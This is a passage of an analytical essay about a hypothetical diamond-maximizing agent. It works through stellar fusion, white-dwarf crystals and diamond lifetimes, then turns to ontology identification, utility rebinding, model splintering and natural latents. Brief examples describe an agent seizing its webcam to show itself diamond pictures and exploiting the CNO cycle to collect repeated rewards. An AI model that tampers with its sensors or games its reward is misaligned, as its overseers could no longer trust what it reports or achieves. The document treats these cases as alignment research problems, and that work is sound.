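The mass cancels because a body twice as heavy has twice as much energy to lose but can safely shine twice as brightly. For gas with the Sun's composition, ε is about 5.3 × 10¹⁴ joules per kilogram and κ is about 0.035 square metres per kilogram, which gives 2.3 million years. Pure hydrogen would take 3.5 million years. Both times are slight overestimates, because the opacity falls as hydrogen turns into helium. Pure helium would take only about 150,000 years, since it releases less than a tenth as much energy per kilogram as hydrogen and has half the opacity.

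Splitting the gas among many small bodies would not save time, as each would take just as long. But a few designs could escape the limit:

- **Burning small batches on a heavier body.** The limit depends on the total mass, so a white dwarf a hundred times heavier than a batch of helium would let it burn a hundred times faster than it could under its own gravity. The agent would need a great many white dwarfs to treat all of its gas this way at once.
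- **Carrying the heat out in moving gas.** The agent could pump hot gas to radiators outside the body, so that the light never had to pass through the outer layers.
- **Letting the fuel explode.** An explosion turns heat into motion before much radiation can escape. The agent would then have to catch carbon moving at up to 10,000 kilometres per second.
- **Confining the gas without gravity.** The Eddington limit would not apply, but the agent would first need a method that could withstand the pressure.

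The agent would have little reason to hurry unless its time was short. With a gain factor of 385, fusion is worth any delay of up to 99.7 percent of the time that diamond can last. A delay of two million years is a tiny fraction of the billions of years that a cold crystal might survive.

Any faster design would also have to get rid of the heat. One solar mass at the Eddington luminosity gives off about 1.4 × 10³¹ watts, roughly 38,000 times the Sun's present output. To radiate that much power at 1,000 kelvin, the agent would need the surface area of a sphere as wide as Neptune's orbit, and finishing ten times sooner would take ten times the area.

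## From hot carbon to cold diamond

When fusion stops, the carbon is still a plasma of bare nuclei and free electrons, and none of it meets the maximizer's definition of diamond. Cooling alone does not turn it into diamond. Carbon made in stars has been cooling for billions of years, and the crystals that result are not diamond.

### The crystals inside white dwarfs

A star like the Sun eventually blows its outer layers into space and leaves its carbon-oxygen core behind as a white dwarf about the size of the Earth. *Nuclear and gravitational energies in stars* (Meynet, Courvoisier and Ekström, 2013) puts the remnant of a one-solar-mass star at about half a solar mass. The rest escapes, most of it still hydrogen and helium.

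A white dwarf has no fuel left, so it slowly cools. In 1968 Hugh van Horn predicted that its core would freeze and give off latent heat, as water does when it turns to ice. At a density of 10⁶ grams per cubic centimetre, oxygen should crystallize at about 3.4 million kelvin and carbon at about 2.1 million, according to *White dwarf stars and the Hubble Deep Field*. A typical white dwarf takes about a billion years to cool that far. The centre freezes first because it is densest.

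Astronomers cannot see into the core, but the latent heat should slow the cooling. White dwarfs should therefore pile up at the brightness where freezing happens, and the pile-up should occur at higher temperatures in heavier stars. Tremblay, Fontaine and colleagues (2019), in *Core crystallisation in evolving white dwarf stars from a pile-up*, looked for this effect in 15,109 white dwarfs within about 330 light years, using distances from the European satellite Gaia. They found a band of stars that crosses the usual cooling tracks right where models predict that white dwarfs release most of the latent heat.

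They also counted the stars between 0.9 and 1.1 solar masses at each brightness. Models without latent heat could not reproduce the peak in those counts. The model that fit best included latent heat and also let oxygen sink as the core froze, which releases gravitational energy and slows the cooling further. The observed peak is narrower and higher than the predicted one, so some details of the models are probably wrong. But no other explanation fits a pile-up that shifts with mass in this way.

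### Why a "diamond star" contains almost no diamond

Crystallized white dwarfs contain crystalline carbon, but it isn't diamond, although the press has called them "diamond stars". The pressure strips every electron from the nuclei, as Baiko (2025) explains in *Short-range ordering and equilibrium structure of binary crystal mixtures of atomic nuclei*, and the electrons spread out almost evenly between them. The nuclei repel one another and settle into a regular pattern. For a single kind of nucleus, the lowest-energy pattern is body-centred cubic, according to *Equation of state to compact objects with ion crystal lattice* (2022). In this pattern each nucleus has eight nearest neighbours, compared with four in diamond.

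At 10⁶ grams per cubic centimetre, neighbouring nuclei are about 3 picometres apart, a fiftieth the length of a bond in diamond. Even the innermost electron shell of a carbon atom has a radius of about 9 picometres, so there is no room for atoms or covalent bonds. The nuclei in the core therefore add nothing to the agent's utility. Waiting for the star to cool further would not help, because pressure rather than heat keeps the electrons free.

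Only a thin surface layer of a white dwarf has a low enough pressure for diamond. In a white dwarf of 0.6 solar masses, the pressure reaches a terapascal (TPa, or about ten million atmospheres) beneath roughly 200 metres of diamond. A layer that thick would hold less than a billionth of the star's mass. Most white dwarfs lack even this layer, because their surfaces are hydrogen or helium.

### Taking a white dwarf apart

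To use this carbon, a diamond maximizer would have to lift it out of the star's gravity. The compressed electrons would help by pushing outward as the star expanded, and would supply about half of the energy. If the electrons move much slower than light, the remaining cost is

E = (3/7) × GM²/R

For a mass M of 0.6 solar masses and a radius R of 0.0125 solar radii, this gives about 5 × 10⁴² joules. *Compact objects for everyone* uses a simpler model, which treats the star as a uniform ball and gives about 3 × 10⁴² joules. Meynet and colleagues' figure of 10⁴³ joules for half a solar mass is higher because it leaves out the electrons' contribution.

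Melting the crystal would take less than a two-thousandth of the energy needed to overcome the star's gravity. *The energetics of crystallizing white dwarfs revisited again* puts the latent heat of a star of this mass at 1.8 × 10³⁹ joules.

Burning 0.6 solar masses of helium to carbon releases about 7 × 10⁴³ joules, and taking the remnant apart would use about 7 percent of that. The agent would need to have stored some of this energy, because a star left alone radiates it away long before the core freezes.

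Existing white dwarfs would still be an attractive source of carbon. Removing their matter takes about 41 keV per nucleon, some 20 times as much energy as removing gas from the Sun's surface. But if two-fifths of the star is carbon, this comes to only 1.2 MeV per carbon atom, compared with 9 MeV for the carbon in solar gas. The sinking oxygen would also help a little by pushing liquid carbon towards the surface, where the agent could reach it first.

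### From plasma to solid

Carbon newly made by fusion, or lifted out of a white dwarf, can cool by expanding. If a simple gas expands to a million times its volume without gaining or losing heat, its temperature falls by a factor of 10,000, for example from 2 × 10⁸ kelvin to 20,000 kelvin. Real carbon would cool less because it releases heat as its nuclei recapture electrons.

| Step | Energy released per carbon atom (eV) |
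|---|---|
| Fusing three helium nuclei | 7,270,000 |
| Cooling the plasma from 2 × 10⁸ kelvin | 180,000 |
| Recapturing six electrons | 1,030 |
| Condensing into a solid | 7.4 |
| Changing from graphite to diamond | −0.02 |

The second row is the thermal energy of the nucleus and its six electrons. The nucleus recaptures the electrons one at a time as it cools, mostly between about a million and ten thousand kelvin, depending on the density. Capturing the first releases 490 eV and capturing the last only 11 eV. The material is then a gas of neutral atoms that can form chemical bonds, for the first time since the burning began.

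The agent would need to remove any oxygen before the gas cooled much further, because carbon and oxygen atoms join to make carbon monoxide. Breaking that bond takes about 11 eV, more than the 7.4 eV that a carbon atom releases by joining a solid. A mixture of two-fifths carbon and three-fifths oxygen by mass has more oxygen atoms than carbon atoms, so nearly all the carbon could end up as carbon monoxide. Magnets could separate the two elements while they were still charged, but this would be difficult until the nuclei had regained different numbers of electrons. Bare carbon and oxygen nuclei have almost exactly the same ratio of charge to mass, so they curve alike in a magnetic field.

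### Diamond instead of graphite

Pure carbon vapour condenses at around 4,000 kelvin, and at low pressure it forms soot or graphite. Graphite doesn't count towards the maximizer's goal, although it is slightly more stable than diamond under these conditions. The difference is only 0.02 eV per atom, so the result depends on how the atoms settle as the solid forms.

One remedy is pressure, which favours diamond because it takes up about a third less space. Royer, Rice and Steffen (2026), in *Modeling Carbon-Based Planets with MAGRATHEA*, use the following boundary between the two forms:

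P = 1.949 + T/400

Here P is in gigapascals (GPa, thousandths of a terapascal) and T is in kelvin. At 1,500 kelvin, diamond is the stable form above 5.7 GPa. Compressing graphite to diamond's smaller volume at that pressure takes about 0.1 eV per atom. The carbon must also be hot, or in contact with a suitable molten metal, because cold graphite turns into diamond extremely slowly even when diamond is more stable.

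Diamond can also grow without high pressure. Manufacturers already use chemical vapour deposition, in which a little methane in hot hydrogen gas deposits carbon on a diamond seed. Hydrogen atoms attach to the surface and keep its carbon in the four-bond arrangement, and they strip away graphite faster than diamond. The agent could reuse the hydrogen, so it would need to hold back only a small part of its supply. Growth is slow. At 10 micrometres an hour, a layer one metre thick takes 11 years. An agent with a star's worth of carbon would need an enormous growing surface, or it could use the gravity of large bodies to compress the carbon.

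### How large a diamond can be

Gravity also limits the size of a diamond. Gathering all the carbon from one solar mass of gas into a single ball would produce another white dwarf. Even a far less massive ball could not be diamond throughout, because other forms of carbon replace diamond at high pressure.

According to *From diamond to BC8 to simple cubic and back* (Martoňák, Galitskiy and colleagues, 2025), the stable form of cold carbon changes from diamond to BC8 at about 1 TPa, and from BC8 to a simple cubic crystal at about 3 TPa. BC8 satisfies the predicate, but a simple cubic crystal does not, because each of its atoms has six nearest neighbours.

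The pressure at the centre of a body depends on its mass and on how much the material compresses. The next table comes from balancing pressure against gravity at each depth in a cold ball of pure carbon. The calculation uses the same formulas for compressed diamond and BC8 as Royer and colleagues use.

| What the body may contain | Highest central pressure | Largest mass (Earths) | Radius (Earths) | Bodies per solar mass of gas |
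|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond only | 1 TPa | 11–12 | 2.3 | about 29,000 |
| Diamond and BC8 | 3 TPa | about 29 | 2.9 | about 12,000 |

The lower limit is consistent with Royer and colleagues' models, in which BC8 appears only above 10 Earth masses. Earth's mass is well within the range, and so is Neptune's if BC8 is allowed. The agent would therefore have to divide its carbon among tens of thousands of planet-sized bodies and keep them from colliding and merging.

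*CEMP stars* (2016) calculates that a ball of solid carbon reaches its greatest radius, about 4.3 times the Earth's, at somewhere between 500 and 1,300 Earth masses. Above that mass, pressure frees the electrons, and adding carbon makes the ball shrink.

The agent would also have to build each body slowly, because matter that falls onto a growing planet heats it. Assembling a diamond of 11 or 12 Earth masses would release about 20 eV per atom, nearly three times the energy that holds an atom in the crystal. If that heat arrived all at once, much of the body would melt or vaporize. A surface at 1,000 kelvin could radiate the heat away in about two million years.

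Some of this heat would help graphite inside the body turn into diamond. The pressure near the surface would be too low for this change, but at 300 kelvin this outer layer of graphite would make up only about half a percent of the mass. The agent could replace it with diamond grown from vapour.

### Making BC8 in the laboratory

Physicists predicted BC8 carbon in the 1980s but only recently identified it. Diamond's bonds are so strong that it tends to survive well past the pressure at which BC8 becomes more stable. In earlier experiments, it remained diamond even when compressed to 2 TPa. *Extreme Metastability of Diamond and its Transformation to BC8 Post-Diamond Phase* (2024) reports simulations in which BC8 forms only after the diamond begins to melt, and within a much narrower range of pressures and temperatures than the one in which BC8 is stable.

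Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Single-crystal X-ray diffraction of BC8 carbon near terapascal pressures*, made BC8 from liquid carbon. They melted a diamond crystal with a shock of more than 1.1 TPa, produced by a one-nanosecond laser pulse. As the shock weakened, some of the liquid crystallized as BC8 at an estimated 830 to 1,000 GPa, while an X-ray pulse recorded the positions of the atomic layers. The BC8 had a density of 7.19 ± 0.45 grams per cubic centimetre, about twice that of ordinary diamond.

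The identification depends on fairly few X-ray spots. In the better of two shots, three spots fitted a single crystal orientation to within about half a degree. In the other, the mismatch was 1.6 degrees. The lattice was also somewhat distorted. But some of the spots could not have come from undistorted diamond, and the two shots gave almost the same density.

Diamond's resistance to turning into BC8 helps the agent. Martoňák and colleagues estimate that, at 1.5 TPa and 4,000 kelvin, a flawless diamond crystal has to cross an energy barrier of about 500 eV to begin the change. The typical thermal energy at that temperature is only about a third of an electronvolt. A cold diamond body somewhat above the limit of 12 Earth masses might therefore stay diamond for an extremely long time.

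Breaking up a body that did contain BC8 would also do little harm. In the same simulations, BC8 changed into a mixture of ordinary and hexagonal diamond at 100 GPa and 3,000 kelvin. It survived at room temperature and zero pressure, although that run covered only five nanoseconds. In all three forms, each atom has four carbon neighbours. Silicon and germanium also keep their BC8 form after the pressure is gone (Stark, 2024, *Supercomputer Simulations of Super-Diamond Suggest a Path to Its Creation*).

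### How long the diamond would last

The agent's utility depends on how long the finished diamond survives as well as how many atoms it contains. The earliest known threat to its survival is that protons and neutrons may eventually decay. Many theories that unify the forces of nature predict proton decay, but nobody has observed it.

The strictest searches use Super-Kamiokande, a detector in a Japanese mine that watches a huge tank of pure water for the flash a decay would produce. Each search sets a minimum lifetime for one kind of decay:

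- *Search for proton decay via p→e+η and p→μ+η* (2024) gives at least 1.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and an eta meson, a short-lived particle.
- *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) gives at least 7.2 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and two neutral pions. It found one candidate event, about what background particles would produce.
- *Search for nucleon decay via p→νπ+ and n→νπ0* (2025) gives at least 1.4 × 10³³ years for the decay of a neutron into a neutrino and a neutral pion. This matters for diamond because half the nucleons in carbon-12 are neutrons.

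Atoms would stop counting as diamond well before the average nucleon decayed. Losing one proton or neutron usually turns carbon-12 into boron-11, either directly or through carbon-11. The boron atom no longer counts, and neither do its four neighbours, because each now has only three carbon neighbours. An atom therefore counts only while all 60 nucleons in its own nucleus and its four neighbours' nuclei survive. If the average nucleon lasted 10³⁴ years, the average atom would stop counting after about 1.7 × 10³² years. Each decay would also release up to about 900 MeV, which could knock other atoms out of place.

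An agent could extend this time by replacing the boron and repairing the lattice, as long as it had energy to do so.

If nucleons do not decay, the next threat to the diamond is quantum tunnelling. In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson estimated that over about 10⁶⁵ years, atoms in even the hardest solids would tunnel past one another, and any rock would flow into a sphere. The true time for diamond could be very different, because it depends exponentially on the height and width of the barriers between atoms. A rough calculation gives 10⁷⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years for a carbon atom to tunnel through a barrier of about 2 eV into an empty site next to it.

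The flow would let carbon settle into its most stable form, although the flow alone would not reduce the agent's utility. Near absolute zero, the most stable form is graphite wherever the pressure is below about 2 GPa. A ball of carbon smaller than the Moon would eventually become graphite throughout. A ball with the mass of the Earth would lose about 3 percent of its diamond, and one of 11 or 12 Earth masses would lose only about 0.4 percent. An agent planning this far ahead would therefore want bodies close to the upper size limit.

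Falcke, Wondrak and van Suijlekom (2024), in *An upper limit to the lifetime of stellar remnants*, propose another limit on how long an object can last. According to Stephen Hawking's theory, black holes slowly lose mass by emitting radiation. Falcke and colleagues argue that any massive object should do the same, because curved space can separate short-lived pairs of particles before they annihilate. In their calculation, the lifetime is proportional to ρ^(−3/2), where ρ is the object's density. They give 3 × 10⁸⁹ years for the Moon, whose density is close to diamond's. The formula gives about 2 × 10⁸⁹ years for a diamond body of 11 or 12 Earth masses, because its own gravity compresses it to a higher density.

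Other physicists dispute the basis of this claim. *Comment on "Gravitational Pair Production and Black Hole Evaporation"* (Ferreiro, Navarro-Salas and Pla, 2023) shows that the underlying formula contradicts exact results. For example, the formula implies a probability greater than one for a purely magnetic field. Its defenders replied that later terms in the calculation might fix some of these problems and that the formula applies only to unchanging situations. Ferreiro and colleagues responded with an unchanging model of the universe in which the formula also fails.

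Akhmedov, Diakonov and Schubert (2024) find in *Complex effective actions and gravitational pair creation* that, at the level of approximation the proposal uses, space whose curvature does not change with time should create no particles. *Lectures in Quantum Gravity* (2024) explains that an object without an event horizon, the boundary of a black hole, stops radiating once the space around it stops changing. A cold diamond planet hardly changes, so it probably would not evaporate in this way. Falcke and colleagues themselves say that the effect is untested and that they do not know whether a single isolated proton could decay through it.

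The slowest process would turn the agent's carbon into iron. Carbon has less binding energy per nucleon than iron, so its nuclei could in principle tunnel together and fuse even at absolute zero. Dyson estimated that all ordinary matter would turn into iron this way after about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years. Falcke and colleagues cite a shorter time for white dwarfs, up to 10¹¹⁰⁰ years. One would expect diamond to take longer, because its nuclei are some fifty times farther apart than those in a white dwarf and have much more repulsion to tunnel through.

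## What the nuclear stage demands of a goal about crystals

An agent could be excellent at mining, chemistry and crystal growth and still believe that atoms are indivisible. In its model, the number of carbon atoms never changes, so the best possible plan is to collect all the existing carbon and turn it into diamond. From one solar mass of gas, it would make about 5 × 10²⁷ kg of diamond and discard the hydrogen and helium.

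Learning nuclear physics would change what "carbon" refers to for the agent, from a basic kind of atom to six protons and some neutrons with electrons around them. It would also raise the most carbon the agent could have to about 385 times the amount already in the gas. The first change affects how the agent states its goal and the second affects how it plans, and an agent can get either one right while getting the other wrong.

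Pärnpuu's *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016) classifies the move from atomic to subatomic theory as a change of granularity, in which a model becomes more or less detailed but still describes the same environment. That fits the change of meaning, but the agent gets 385 times as much carbon because the atomic model was wrong about what can happen, not just less detailed.

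A capable agent would probably not believe in indivisible atoms for long, because sunlight is hard to explain without nuclear reactions. If every twelve nucleons in the Sun released as much energy as a carbon atom does when it joins a diamond, the Sun would burn out in about 10,000 years.

### An agent that cares only about fundamental atoms

Yudkowsky's example of an agent that cannot give up the atomic view is a variant of AIXI, an idealized agent described by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about how its actions lead to its sensory inputs and rewards. Each hypothesis is a program, and the only part of the program with a known meaning is its prediction of the agent's inputs. Yudkowsky explains in the Arbital article on ontology identification that there is no general way to look inside such a program and count the diamonds. Rewarding the agent for seeing pictures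 of diamonds would not help, because it could take control of its webcam and show itself those pictures.

AIXI-atomic avoids this problem by considering only universes made of classical atoms. Each hypothesis is a list of atoms and their bonds, with carbon labelled as type 6, so the agent can count the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. To keep the example simple, Yudkowsky places the agent on an impermeable computer inside each universe and gives it a fixed rule for turning simulated light into webcam data. The agent takes whichever action leads to the most expected diamond.

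In the real universe, the webcam would eventually record experiments that no simple arrangement of classical atoms can explain. AIXI-atomic cannot consider a universe made of nuclei and quantum fields, so its simplest remaining hypothesis is an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates nuclear and quantum physics and feeds the results to the webcam. The agent would therefore try to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside that computer. Yudkowsky says it is not obvious how the agent would behave.

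He also describes AIXI-atomic as caring only about fundamental carbon, and the formula for expected utility shows why this is more than a figure of speech:

EU(a) = Σₕ P(h) × U(h, a)

Here a is an action and h runs over the hypotheses. A hypothesis has no effect on the agent's choice if it has zero probability or if every action has the same utility under it, because it then adds the same amount to each action's total. An agent that assigns zero probability to the existence of nuclei therefore behaves the same as one that is indifferent to everything made of them.

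AIXI-atomic could still predict fusion, because the simulation in its best hypothesis has to match everything the webcam records, including what happens to hot helium. But the simulated carbon nuclei are not type-6 objects, so they would not count toward its goal. The agent would know how to make 385 times as much carbon but would have no reason to do it for the carbon's sake. The agent that believes in indivisible atoms would value the new carbon but cannot predict that fusion would produce it.

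### Translating the goal into a new model

The obvious remedy is to tell the agent that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons. Yudkowsky calls this utility rebinding and writes that nobody has a general formula for it. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already proposed a method for small models with a finite number of states.

In such a model, the agent takes an action x, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. A matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model has matrices T₀ and A₀ and the new one has T₁ and A₁. The method then has three steps:

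1. Find a map φ from the new model to the old one. It assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states.
2. Find a second map ψ in the other direction. (De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.)
3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

De Blanc chooses the maps so that each model can stand in for the other. Starting from a new state, the agent should be able to translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold in reverse, and the sensor readings should agree as well. The best maps minimize

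Σₓ [KL(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + KL(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + KL(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + KL(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match and infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen. The formula does not use the names of the states, because de Blanc wanted only the structure of the two models to matter.

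De Blanc tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four positions, then learns that it has five. A simple search found several local optima. The best of ten runs matched the ends of the old corridor to those of the new one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. The agent's goal became the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models.

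### Three helium atoms and one carbon atom

De Blanc did not apply his method to nuclear physics, but a version of the diamond problem with two states is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that a container holds either three helium atoms or a diamond to which one carbon atom belongs. Call these states "helium" and "diamond". The agent can wait, or it can process the contents, which means heating, burning, cooling and crystallizing them in one step. The two models disagree about one case:

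| Starting state and action | Result in the atomic model | Result in the nuclear model |
|---|---|---|
| Helium, wait | helium | helium |
| Helium, process | helium | diamond |
| Diamond, wait | diamond | diamond |
| Diamond, process | diamond | diamond |

The sensors can distinguish the states, and the original utility is 1 for diamond and 0 for helium. The natural translation matches each state in one model to the state with the same name in the other. De Blanc's formula gives this translation an infinite penalty because helium can never become diamond in the atomic model but always does in the nuclear model.

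The formula's value is lowest when φ translates new helium as old helium with certainty, and new diamond as old diamond with probability 0.80 and as old helium with probability 0.20. The translated utility is then 0.80 for diamond and 0 for helium, so the agent still prefers diamond. In the nuclear model, processing helium produces diamond, so the agent chooses fusion.

The method therefore preserves the order of the agent's preferences. It does not need to add anything to the goal to make fusion attractive, because the transition matrix T₁ provides the new route and the translated utility function only has to assign value to the result.

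The figure of 0.80 is an artifact of making the nuclear model reproduce the atomic model's predictions. In the atomic model, processed helium stays helium. In the nuclear model, processing always ends in diamond, so the predictions can match only if φ sometimes maps diamond to helium. The size of the error depends on how many actions the designer lists. Adding 99 actions that change nothing in either model would raise the utility of diamond from 0.80 to about 0.995. The error matters because de Blanc expects an agent to spread its belief over many models, and such an agent would give too little weight to the ones in which fusion works. A constant discount would not matter to an agent with a single model.

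The sensors are also essential. Without them, the two states of the atomic model behave identically, since the agent's actions change neither. Every translation that favours diamond then has a counterpart that fits equally well but favours helium. An agent that used the helium translation would protect its helium instead of fusing it.

A larger atomic model would make this confusion less likely, because carbon and helium undergo different chemical reactions. But the infinite penalty would remain wherever the old model strictly forbids a nuclear reaction.

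### The predicate from gas to crystal

Once the agent has defined carbon by its protons, the diamond predicate has a clear value at every stage of the plan.

| Stage | Value of the predicate | What the agent needs to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon already in diamond | 1 inside the crystal | how long the crystal will last |
| Hydrogen and helium gas | no carbon to test | how much gas it can collect |
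| Burning plasma | 0 | how many carbon nuclei form and survive |
| Cooling carbon vapour | 0 | whether it forms carbon monoxide, graphite or diamond |
| Finished diamond | 1 inside the crystal | how long the crystal will last |

The predicate is zero in the plasma because no nucleus there has covalent bonds, so Yudkowsky's utility function needs no special rule for plasma. A newly formed carbon nucleus adds a term to the sum, but that term stays at zero until the atom becomes part of a crystal. The designers would not have to decide whether some plasmas are intrinsically better than others.

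The plasma affects the plan only through the probability of each outcome. If s stands for a possible later history of cold matter, the expected utility of the plan is

EU(plan) = Σₛ P(s | plan) × U(s)

The utility U(s) depends on crystals, but the probability P(s | plan) depends on reaction rates, densities and temperatures in the plasma. An agent with a flawless definition of diamond could still fail if its nuclear physics were wrong. For example, it might know about the triple-alpha process but not that carbon captures helium. It would then have no reason to avoid burning helium slowly at 10⁸ kelvin until none was left. It would expect almost pure carbon, but less than 1 percent of the product would be carbon.

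The predictions can leave out some details. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) discusses "value equivalent" models, which can be inaccurate and still support good planning because they are right about whatever affects value. For a large mass of burning helium, the agent needs the temperature, the density and the proportion of each type of nucleus, but it does not need to follow individual nuclei.

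Designers might give the plasma some value anyway, so that the agent gets credit for progress long before any diamond exists. According to a 1999 result that the same paper reviews, such extra rewards are sure to leave the best behaviour unchanged only if they take the form of a difference of potentials. The agent then loses for moving backwards what it gained for moving forwards.

An agent rewarded for every new carbon-12 nucleus, with no penalty for destroying one, could exploit the CNO cycle. Each turn of the cycle burns four protons, destroys a carbon-12 nucleus and later makes another, so the agent could collect one reward per turn while the amount of carbon stayed the same. A penalty equal to the reward would remove the incentive.

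*General agents contain world models* (2025) is relevant to whether an agent could manage the nuclear stage without accurate predictions. It argues that an agent able to generalize to new goals must have learned a model of its environment. A diamond maximizer has only one final goal, so the result does not apply to it directly. But making diamond from a star involves many intermediate goals, such as separating nitrogen, stopping a burn at the right moment and catching carbon as it cools. An agent that could achieve any of these on demand would closely resemble the agents in the paper. It could hardly learn to do this by trial and error if each trial used up a large part of a star.

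### Which nuclei count as carbon

When the plasma cools, the agent needs a rule for deciding which nuclei count as carbon. An agent that believed in indivisible atoms never had to distinguish between having six protons, having been carbon at the start and having always been carbon, because every carbon atom in its model met all three descriptions. In nuclear physics, a nucleus can meet some of these descriptions but not others, and the agent's choice between them determines whether fusion is worth anything to it. The next table gives the largest amount of carbon that would count under each description, as a multiple of the amount already present.

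| What counts as carbon | If atoms were permanent | With nuclear reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Any nucleus that now has six protons | 1 | about 385 |
| Only atoms that were carbon when the agent started | 1 | 1 |
| Only atoms that have always been carbon | 1 | 0 |

The last rule gives zero because every carbon nucleus formed from lighter particles after the Big Bang. The middle rule would give the agent a workable goal but no reason to fuse anything.

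In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown "model splintering". It happens when the features used to define a goal stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation is the task of extending the goal to these new situations. His example is a set of images in which smiling people always appear with the word "happy" and other people with the word "sad". Once an AI system learns to change the text, it has to consider whether its reward depended on the faces or the words.

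Armstrong says that some concepts have a single natural successor and others have several. Temperature has at least two, one in physics and one in the study of how warmth feels. He thinks concepts in physics are usually easy, because the old concept often approximates something in the new theory.

Carbon seems to be one of the easy cases. The number of protons determines how many electrons a neutral atom has, and the electrons determine its chemistry. Newly made carbon-12 is also physically identical to existing carbon-12, so an agent could exclude it only by keeping a record of where each nucleus came from, which a goal about making diamond gives it no reason to do.

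Labelled examples alone, however, would not determine whether diamond made from new carbon counts. A comment on the LessWrong post *implications of automated ontology identification* explains that two possible concepts can agree on every labelled example and disagree about a new case. A system that must never wrongly answer "yes" then has to answer "no". Every diamond that people had labelled before they knew about fusion would fit the first two rules in the table. Such a system would therefore not count diamond made from new carbon, and the agent would lose its reason to use fusion.

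A smaller question is which isotopes count as carbon. Yudkowsky asks whether a maximizer that has just discovered neutrons would count carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. He compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. In both cases, analyzing a familiar concept reveals borderline cases it never had to cover, and deciding them is partly a question of values.

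His definition of the diamond maximizer's goal allows any number of neutrons. But the Arbital article on ontology identification also sketches a way to search an unfamiliar model for carbon by its structure. The target there is anything made of six each of three kinds of smaller thing, which describes only carbon-12. About 1.1 percent of the carbon on Earth is carbon-13. With that target, an atom in a diamond would count only if it and its four neighbours were all carbon-12, so about 5 percent of the atoms in an ordinary diamond would not count.

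The nuclear part of the plan would hardly change, because the agent would mostly make carbon-12 under either rule. The borderline cases would matter more if the easiest product to make were one of them.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, defends a similar way of avoiding hard cases. Its main proposal requires correct answers only when they would be unambiguous to someone who understood the situation. An agent could likewise plan to produce cold crystals of carbon-12 without deciding whether stranger materials count as diamond.

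### Concepts that survive a change of theory

Yudkowsky expects a realistic agent to use multi-level maps, which describe the same world in different ways for different tasks. The agent would think about wings when designing an aircraft, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. When he wrote, there was no formal theory of how to assign probabilities across these levels. He also expected the problem to appear well before an agent discovered new physics, because even a more efficient way of representing diamonds could break the link between the agent's goal and its model.

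To make carbon by fusion, a diamond maximizer would have to change how it describes matter at least twice. It would start with a chemical description of the gas, switch to a nuclear one for the fusion, and return to a chemical one to grow the crystals. At each change it would have to carry over the right information, especially the number of nuclei of each element.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give a mathematical account of which concepts are sure to survive such a change. They consider two agents that make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variables must fully account for the connection between the observations. One agent can guarantee that its variable Λ is a function of the other agent's variables exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

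- **Mediation:** given the value of Λ, the two observations are independent.
- **Redundancy:** either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

These conditions are enough because both observations contain Λ. Everything the observations have in common must pass through the other agent's hidden variables, so those variables must determine Λ. The conditions are also necessary, because the other agent might use either X₁ or X₂ as its hidden variable, so Λ has to follow from each of them. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the result still holds approximately when the conditions are only approximately true.

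One example is the temperature of a gas. Any moderately large part of the gas is enough to determine it, and given the temperature, the detailed motions in distant parts are nearly independent. Another is a system in which some quantities persist and everything else becomes scrambled. The persistent quantities connect the system's earlier and later states.

A sealed container of cold reacting chemicals seems to fit this second example. After enough time, the positions and bonds of the atoms give little information about their original arrangement, but the number of atoms of each element has not changed. The carbon count should therefore translate between an atomic model and a nuclear one, at least for observations on which the models agree.

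The guarantee does not hold through the plasma stage, because nuclear reactions change the number of carbon atoms. Over the whole burn, only quantities such as the number of nucleons and the total electric charge stay fixed. From these the agent could calculate the most carbon it could make, but not how much it would actually get. The two models also make different predictions about hot helium, so the theorem's starting assumption fails there. The concept of carbon is stable before and after the plasma stage, but the agent needs nuclear physics to connect the two.

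*Natural Latents* is part of a wider disagreement about how alien the concepts of advanced AI systems will be. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, if "natural abstraction" works, most human concepts will translate faithfully into a strong AI system's internal ontology. The post gives Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view a probability of about 10 to 20 percent. Carbon is a poor test of which side is right, because even a pessimist could expect an AI system to have a concept of something so basic to chemistry.

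### What separation of scales protects

One might hope that the wide gap between chemical and nuclear energies would keep nuclear processes from affecting a goal about crystals.

To check whether a cold carbon atom in finished diamond has four carbon neighbours, the agent needs to know the positions of the nuclei and the arrangement of the electrons. It doesn't need to know how the protons and neutrons move inside each nucleus, or whether the nucleus was made in a red giant or a machine. New discoveries about quarks would also be unlikely to change the answer.

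The lifetime of the crystal is an exception. Diamond made of carbon-11 would pass the same chemical test as ordinary diamond, but the agent would need nuclear physics to know that it would soon decay and was therefore worth far less.

The energy gap does not limit the agent's methods. Chemistry is accurate for cold matter, and cold matter left to itself almost never undergoes fusion. At room temperature, the exponential factor for reaching the Hoyle state is around 10^(−6,400,000). At 10⁸ kelvin it is about 10⁻¹⁹, which is enough to make carbon if the gas is dense enough. The agent can choose the temperature, so it can leave the range where an effective theory like chemistry is accurate.

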